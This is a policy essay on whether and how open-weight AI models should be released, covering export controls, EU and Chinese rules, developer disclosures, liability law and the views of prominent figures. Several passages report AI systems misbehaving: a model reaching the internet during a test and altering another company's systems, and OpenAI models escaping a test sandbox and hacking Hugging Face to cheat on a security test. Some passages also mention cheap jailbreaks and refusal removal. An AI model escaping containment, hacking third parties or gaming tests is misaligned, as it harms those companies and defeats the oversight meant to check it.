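The Commerce Department's June 2026 export order, which led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, also covered Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order treated access to a hosted model as an export, and argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

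The Trump administration also started a voluntary safety review programme. Few details are public, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reported in August that it apparently excluded open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, who feared export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign went too far, because a government can review open models without banning them all.

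The exclusion looks odd when applied to Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and changed another company's internal systems. Meta was already planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the exclusion works as MacCarthy describes, publishing them would have exempted version 1.2 from a review that the government wanted for closed models, even though Meta would have less power to fix the model after release.

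Opponents of such reviews argue that they are pointless because anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weak because a closed developer can screen fine-tuning requests and ban customers. A better answer is that a review can include worst-case testing before the developer decides whether to release the model.

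MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail. The ban could apply to websites such as Hugging Face and to large cloud companies, which most users rely on. It would probably stop ordinary businesses and many casual users, but a determined group could still use a private copy or a foreign host. MacCarthy accepts that enforcing the ban abroad would need international cooperation, particularly with China.

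### Chinese developers under Chinese and EU rules

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less coverage of problems specific to advanced AI, such as how to test for unexpected abilities. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to publish.

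EU law may require more of Chinese developers than these measures do. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that make a model available in the EU, including as a download. GPAI Safeguards, a compliance website, reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance did not take part in the Code of Practice. If their models pose systemic risk, the companies must still meet the Act's safety duties and show how they do so by other means. Enforcement will be harder against a company that has little business in Europe and has already published its weights.

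### What open-weight developers report

Laws and codes matter less if nobody can tell what developers do. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten model families from 2025. They took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a foundation model that year, and chose each one's most downloaded model as of mid-October. Neither Meta nor Mistral is among the ten.

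| Reporting on safety-related data curation | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
| About a paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (Nvidia), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 (Z.ai), EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML) |

Six of the ten mention data curation for safety, but some of these passages concern later safety training rather than the removal of dangerous documents from the main training data. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in its study of gpt-oss. None of the ten reported tamper-resistant training, staged release, or methods for tracing copies of the model.

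Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. It may have used a safeguard without describing it, or decided that the available methods didn't work well enough. The second reason would be understandable for tamper-resistant training, which has held up poorly in independent tests. It is less convincing for omitting tampering tests, which any developer able to fine-tune its model can run.

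A benchmark set at the median of this group would require only a few sentences about data curation, while one set at the leaders' level would require OpenAI's tests on a retrained model. The survey therefore gives regulators a strong reason not to use the median as the standard, at least for models with dangerous abilities.

Staged release is no longer unusual. In 2026, Meta, Moonshot, Thinking Machines and Z.ai all offered models to users or partners before publishing the weights. Reporting on worst-case abilities is still uneven. Thinking Machines described tests of these abilities for Inkling, but Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 did not.

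The survey records disclosures, and its table is explicitly not a scorecard. One problem with using it as a scorecard would be how to treat guard models. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released them, but the table leaves them out because users can disable them. Awarding points for these guards would credit protection that an attacker can delete, but they still have value to honest businesses, which an index that ignored them would miss. It would be fairer to score the guards only for the users they protect, and to score the downloaded model separately on tests with its safeguards removed.

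### Policies at companies that release both kinds of model

Google runs its Gemini models as a service and publishes the weights of its Gemma models. Casper and colleagues list Google among the closed developers that have reported approaching critical risk thresholds and that rely on safety training, content classifiers and enforcement of their usage policies. Gemma 3's documentation contained only a short passage on safe data and nothing on tampering. Gemma models are usually smaller and less capable, and a weak model needs fewer safeguards, so the difference isn't necessarily a double standard. To show that it applies one standard to both, Google would have to report how capable a retrained Gemma is and the level of capability at which it would keep the weights private.

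Meta has had a written safety framework since early 2025, but Özcan and colleagues found that it didn't commit the company to publishing the results. Meta then released the weights of its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against the framework. California's SB 53 now requires Meta to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the date it releases any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Below that level, California lets Meta decide whether to publish one. GPAI Safeguards reports that Meta refused to sign the EU Code, citing legal uncertainties, so it has to show compliance with the EU AI Act in some other way.

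In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues could find only a framework for moderating inputs from Mistral, with no testing of dangerous capabilities. But GPAI Safeguards lists Mistral as a signatory to the whole Code. If Mistral develops a model with systemic risk, it will therefore have to write down what level of risk it accepts, test the model against likely attackers and keep it off the market if the risk is too high.

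## Whether open release itself falls below the benchmark

A developer can filter its training data, test a modified copy of the model and delay the release, and critics may still object that it published the weights at all. Their argument has five premises:

1. A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold should reduce the risk by as much as the leading developers do at that threshold.
2. The leaders do this with controls that need custody of the weights, meaning that the developer decides who holds a copy.
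3. A developer that publishes the weights gives up custody.
4. No substitute reduces the risk by as much.
5. The benefits of openness don't excuse the shortfall.

If all five hold, publishing the weights of a model at that threshold falls below the benchmark. The argument doesn't apply to weaker models, and it assumes the benchmark is set at the leaders' level. Many open releases would meet a benchmark set at the median.

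### Does a hosted service's standard apply to a download?

An open-weight developer could dispute the first premise by arguing that publishing model weights and running a service are different kinds of work, each with its own good practice. On this view, classifiers are good practice for running a service, and a developer that only publishes weights should not be faulted for lacking them.

An open-weight model has the same dangerous abilities as a hosted one, but its developer chose a form of release that rules out the safeguards that depend on hosting. Moonshot and Meta, for example, could have gone on offering their models only as a service. Choosing how to release a model is itself a safety decision, and the benchmark should cover it.

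US negligence law supports the same conclusion. According to Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of carelessness. But following industry custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few owners supplied radios at the time. A court could likewise expect an AI company to take more precautions than the median developer takes.

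The complaint that the leaders' practice isn't purely about safety is harder to answer. Closed developers charge for access, so they would keep their weights private even if the models were harmless. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng (2026), who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and has long supported open models, accuses them of stoking fear and lobbying to hold back open-weight competitors. The accusation is a good reason not to treat private weights as proof of caution. But some of the leaders' controls cost them business, as when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release.

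Even companies that defend open weights keep their strongest models closed. In July 2026, 25 organisations signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. OpenAI and Google had joined them by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The first premise is reasonable as long as it demands an equal reduction in risk and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that safety duties open models can't meet would in practice prohibit them. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024, which would have required safety certifications and continuing duties after release. A developer can't fulfil those continuing duties for copies it doesn't control.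 A standard based on risk leaves open-weight developers free to find another way to comply, although for some models nobody may yet know of one.

### Closed safeguards fail too

The second premise is that custody works. The letter's signatories reply that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a security test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later admitted that the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber abilities. By then it had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided the work among other teams, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

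OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident is weak evidence about the classifiers that customers face. But it shows that a company can lose control of what a model does even when it keeps the weights private. Other failures are more relevant to misuse by customers, including the universal jailbreaks that cost FAR.AI less than $300 and Anthropic's 11 months of running contractor traffic without its biological-weapons filters.

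A fair benchmark should therefore use the protection that closed developers really provide. In the earlier worked example, the hosted model left 10.4 units of risk and the open release left 102 once altered copies were in circulation. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that thieves steal the hosted model's weights and publish them. The expected risk of the hosted release is then

0.9 × 10.4 + 0.1 × 102 = 19.6 units.

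An open-weight developer's substitute now has to match 19.6 units instead of 10.4. The substitute that failed at 19.2 units under unfavourable assumptions would now narrowly pass. Security failures at closed companies therefore make the fourth premise easier to challenge. They don't refute the second, because even a 50% chance of a public leak would leave the hosted model at about 56 units, well below 102.

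The third premise is true almost by definition, but keeping custody of one model may achieve little if rivals have similar ones. *Model Panic*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, questions whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily. This objection has some force, since a comparable open-weight model appeared about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. But it doesn't help the company that publishes such a model's weights first, because that release ends the defenders' head start.

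### What the substitutes achieve against each threat

Whether a substitute matches the leaders' controls depends on what the developer is trying to prevent.

| Threat | Most promising substitute | Does it match the leaders' controls? |
|---|---|---|
| A casual user who wants dangerous facts about biology | Filtered training data | Plausibly, until someone posts a retrained copy |
| A small group that needs help with a long laboratory project | Filtered training data that resists retraining | Nobody has shown this |
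| A criminal who wants working exploits | Repairing software before release | Only where users have installed the repairs |
| A business that weakens refusals by accident | Tamper-resistant training and a guard model | Sometimes |
| A state weapons programme | None of much use | The leaders' own controls may fail here too |

The fourth premise is strongest for small groups seeking help with weapons and for criminals seeking exploits. In the worked example, the small group accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two releases, so matching the leading developers' safeguards against casual users and accidents would not be enough.

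A defender of open release can reply that nobody has proved the substitutes inadequate for the largest models either. Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous biology depends on particular protocols, reagents and results, which a model learns from specific documents and can't simply work out. If so, filtering could make a strong model much less dangerous. But the company concedes that a capable model might deduce what the filter removed.

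The dispute is partly over who has to prove what. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if evidence shows, with a minimum level of confidence, that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. That is a sensible rule for legislators, who can do a lot of damage by banning things on weak evidence. It fits a developer's own decision less well. The developer can test the model before release and can't undo the release afterward, so it should have to show that its substitute for closed developers' safeguards works.

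The fourth premise could also become false. Hedlin wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying open-weight models that meet set safety and performance criteria, and to pay only on delivery. Developers would then have a strong financial reason to make substitutes work.

### What the public would lose

Open weights have large benefits, but only the benefits that people would lose without them should be weighed against the risk. A developer could provide much of a model's value without releasing the weights, by offering the model as a service and giving some outsiders closer access.

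Research is one of the clearest benefits of open release. Thinking Machines points out that researchers discovered how shallow refusals are by studying open weights. They found, for example, that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity could remove refusals, and that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Outsiders could not have done this work through an ordinary chat service. But it didn't require a model at a dangerous threshold, and developers can give vetted researchers access to stronger models.

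Defenders' access is harder to replace. When commercial models refused to help investigate the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. Ng sees this as a clear example of open models making people safer.

Closed developers can respond by approving defenders in advance. Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, advises companies to apply for OpenAI's trusted-access programme before they need it. But he accepted, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that tight restrictions had delayed defenders. A small hospital is unlikely to have applied before it is attacked, so vetted access would replace only part of what it gets from an open model.

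Open models also save people a lot of money. Tech Policy Press cites a Mozilla report that found open models do about a third of the world's AI work for about 4% of the spending. Most of this work probably doesn't need a model at a dangerous threshold. The industry letter itself recommends keeping the most capable models for the hardest problems and using efficient, specialised ones for everything else.

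Concentrated power is the hardest concern to address without open release. If a few companies host all the strongest models, they decide who can use them, at what price and for what purpose. A vetting programme leaves that power with them. Open weights disperse it to some extent, though people still need expensive chips to run the largest models. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute (2026), Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging organisation Signal, accepts that open weights can help with confidentiality and reuse, but argues that open-source software's reputation for decentralising power doesn't carry over neatly to AI. Nobel and colleagues add that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their position.

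### Do these benefits count in safety law?

The *Edwards* test weighs a risk against the employer's own sacrifice. A developer could count lost revenue and the cost of running a hosted service, but probably not what researchers or small businesses would lose. British policy does accept that society may tolerate some risk for the sake of a benefit. That principle helps decide whether an activity should go on at all, but it doesn't excuse an employer from taking reasonable precautions.

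US negligence law is more generous to open-weight developers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to other legal doctrines partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. An open-weight developer could therefore point to the research and competition that open release makes possible.

The choice between the two approaches can decide a case. In the worked example, keeping the weights private avoids 102 − 10.4 = 91.6 units of harm. Suppose the public would lose 150 units of benefit that a hosted service and vetted access couldn't provide. A simple cost-benefit comparison favours publishing. If the *Edwards* test counted the public's loss at all, the sacrifice would be about 1.6 times the harm avoided. That is probably not grossly disproportionate, so under that test the developer should still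 keep the weights private. If the public would lose only 50 units, both tests favour keeping them private.

Giving away something valuable doesn't entitle a developer to be careless about it either. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi compares the belief that open-source developers escape liability to the discredited doctrine of charitable immunity, which protected charities from being sued for harm they caused.

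The fifth premise is therefore plausible but not always true. It is weakest for a model that mainly threatens software, since the same ability also helps defenders, and strongest for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

### Release as a design choice

Under product liability law in many US states, a person who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would apply this test to AI. Someone harmed by a criminal using a downloaded model might argue that hosting the same model behind classifiers was an obvious alternative.

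The developer could answer that a hosted service is a different product. A convertible protects people less in a rollover than a car with a fixed steel roof, but a fixed roof would defeat the purpose of a convertible. Likewise, a hosted model can't run offline or keep all of a hospital's data on the hospital's own computers. The injured person would have a better case if the alternative were also open, such as the same model with dangerous biology filtered out, or the same weights released after defenders had patched their software.

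One further obstacle is that the law may not treat downloadable weights as a product. A Florida federal court let a design-defect claim over an AI chatbot proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). But that chatbot was a hosted service, and Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the areas where product liability has limited scope.

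The other obstacle is that a manufacturer can often avoid liability if somebody substantially altered the product after it was sold, and removing a model's refusals looks like a substantial alteration. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill under which a modification would not count as a substantial alteration if the developer knew or should have known that the release would enable it. People have removed the refusals from so many open models that a developer could hardly claim not to have foreseen it.

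A negligence claim does not depend on whether a model counts as a product. According to a summary of Ramakrishnan's article on The ALI Adviser, only negligence is broad enough to cover open-source release, poor weight security and internal use of models. A court could then apply the same test of reasonable care to a company that publishes its weights and to one whose carelessness lets thieves take them.

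However, Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that retrains its model to find the worst case may create evidence for a future claim against itself, but it can plead ignorance if it never looks. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government or neutral experts to check developers' work before anyone is harmed.

### Where prominent participants stand

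Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to making the argument but does not draw its conclusion. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to determine whether openness adds risk and whether developers can reduce it.

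Amodei rejects the industry letter's suggestion that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing a defense would take years. Anthropic would benefit commercially from limits on open models, but the point about biology doesn't depend on trusting the company.

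Brockman accepts temporary restrictions. In 2026, OpenAI began releasing its strongest cyber abilities only to trusted defenders. But Brockman told Stratechery that it is "very important" for these abilities not to stay confined to a few labs forever. On this view, the problem is publishing too early, because defenders need to get the tools first.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disputes the second and fifth premises. He told Axios (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026) that outside researchers make open models more secure by finding and fixing their weaknesses, and that relying on a single model would create a single point of attack. He has an interest too, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Huang also wants Claude Mythos to be available to everyone, but "as a service", with companies relying on testing and rapid fixes. A developer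 can make rapid fixes for every user only if it has custody of the weights, so this proposal challenges the argument less than it first appears to.

Ng objects to the emphasis on safe models. A hammer can help or harm depending on who holds it, so Ng would rather promote responsible use than try to make the tool safe, though Ng thinks models should refuse clearly criminal requests. But users can't be held responsible unless they can be identified, and the developer has no records of how a private copy is used.

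Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has helped build open models, holds a more mixed view. In April, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* acknowledged that cyber abuse might be a red line that makes releasing models above some threshold "morally grey". By July, in *Kimi K3*, Lambert thought an open-weight Mythos would do relatively little damage, but expected far more dangerous models to follow. Lambert described it as very safe for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear, and thought an open model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks. Lambert opposes heavy-handed rules because open models will eventually cross the same thresholds, and a ban might lull people into neglecting their defences.

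Elizabeth Seger, now at the British think tank Demos, reached a similar judgement earlier. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that the risks of open-sourcing some future models might outweigh the benefits, and that developers should therefore not open-source them, at least at first. It also considered other ways to achieve the aims of open source, such as giving selected outsiders access.

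The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, has turned this into a system of tiers. Most models could remain open. For models above a safety threshold that have clear scientific value, developers would let only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a controlled environment without downloading them. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier. Vetted researchers could still leak the weights, so the controlled environment is safer for the most dangerous models.

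None of these people or groups proposes to ban open weights altogether. Most could accept a period of restricted access for a model that is clearly ahead of what people can already download. They disagree over how long the restriction should last, how dangerous the model has to be and who has to produce the evidence.

### Three cases

In the first case, a model stays below every threshold even after its developer has removed its refusals, retrained it for harmful tasks and given it search and other tools. The first premise doesn't apply, so the developer can publish the weights without falling below the benchmark. The developer should still take the steps any developer can take, including publishing its test results, and leave a margin below the thresholds in case retraining methods improve. OpenAI's gpt-oss came close to this case in August 2025.

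Inkling is a less clear case because Thinking Machines judged it against existing open models, some of which might already have exceeded an absolute threshold.

The second model would have crossed a threshold in biology, but its developer filtered the relevant documents out of the training data. It scores at chance on questions about dangerous pathogens. Whether the developer may publish it depends on how far capable testers can restore the ability. They should retrain the model on specialist data, give it the missing papers and see how far it can guide a novice through a long project. If the model stays well below the threshold, it is in the same position as the first model on biology. The developer would still have to test its hacking ability.

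If the testers restore the ability, or the developer never has anyone try, open release falls below the benchmark. No developer has published such a result for a frontier-scale model. Delaying release is also a poor remedy for biological risks. The developer should instead host the model behind classifiers and let vetted researchers study it.

The third model is good at hacking. One possible threshold for this is OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches by developing working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or by giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the third model's refusals, so the refusals reduce the risk very little, and the developer has to rely on defenders fixing their software first.

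If a model is the first open one with such abilities, publishing its weights after only a few days or weeks falls below the benchmark. GLM-5.3 fits this description fairly well. It matched abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, its safeguards were easy to remove, and Z.ai held back the weights for only 11 to 14 days. No attacks using GLM-5.3 are publicly known, and it may not meet every part of OpenAI's definition. But Z.ai has not shown that its delay or its work with defenders reduced the risk as much as continuing to withhold the weights would have.

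A developer that publishes a similar model some months later has a better defence if its model is no cheaper or easier to use than the open ones already available. Average scores are a poor way to judge this. On average, Kimi K3 got only about halfway through AISI's simulated attack, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to Forkast. A criminal with a private copy can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, so the developer should compare how often each model succeeds and what a success costs.
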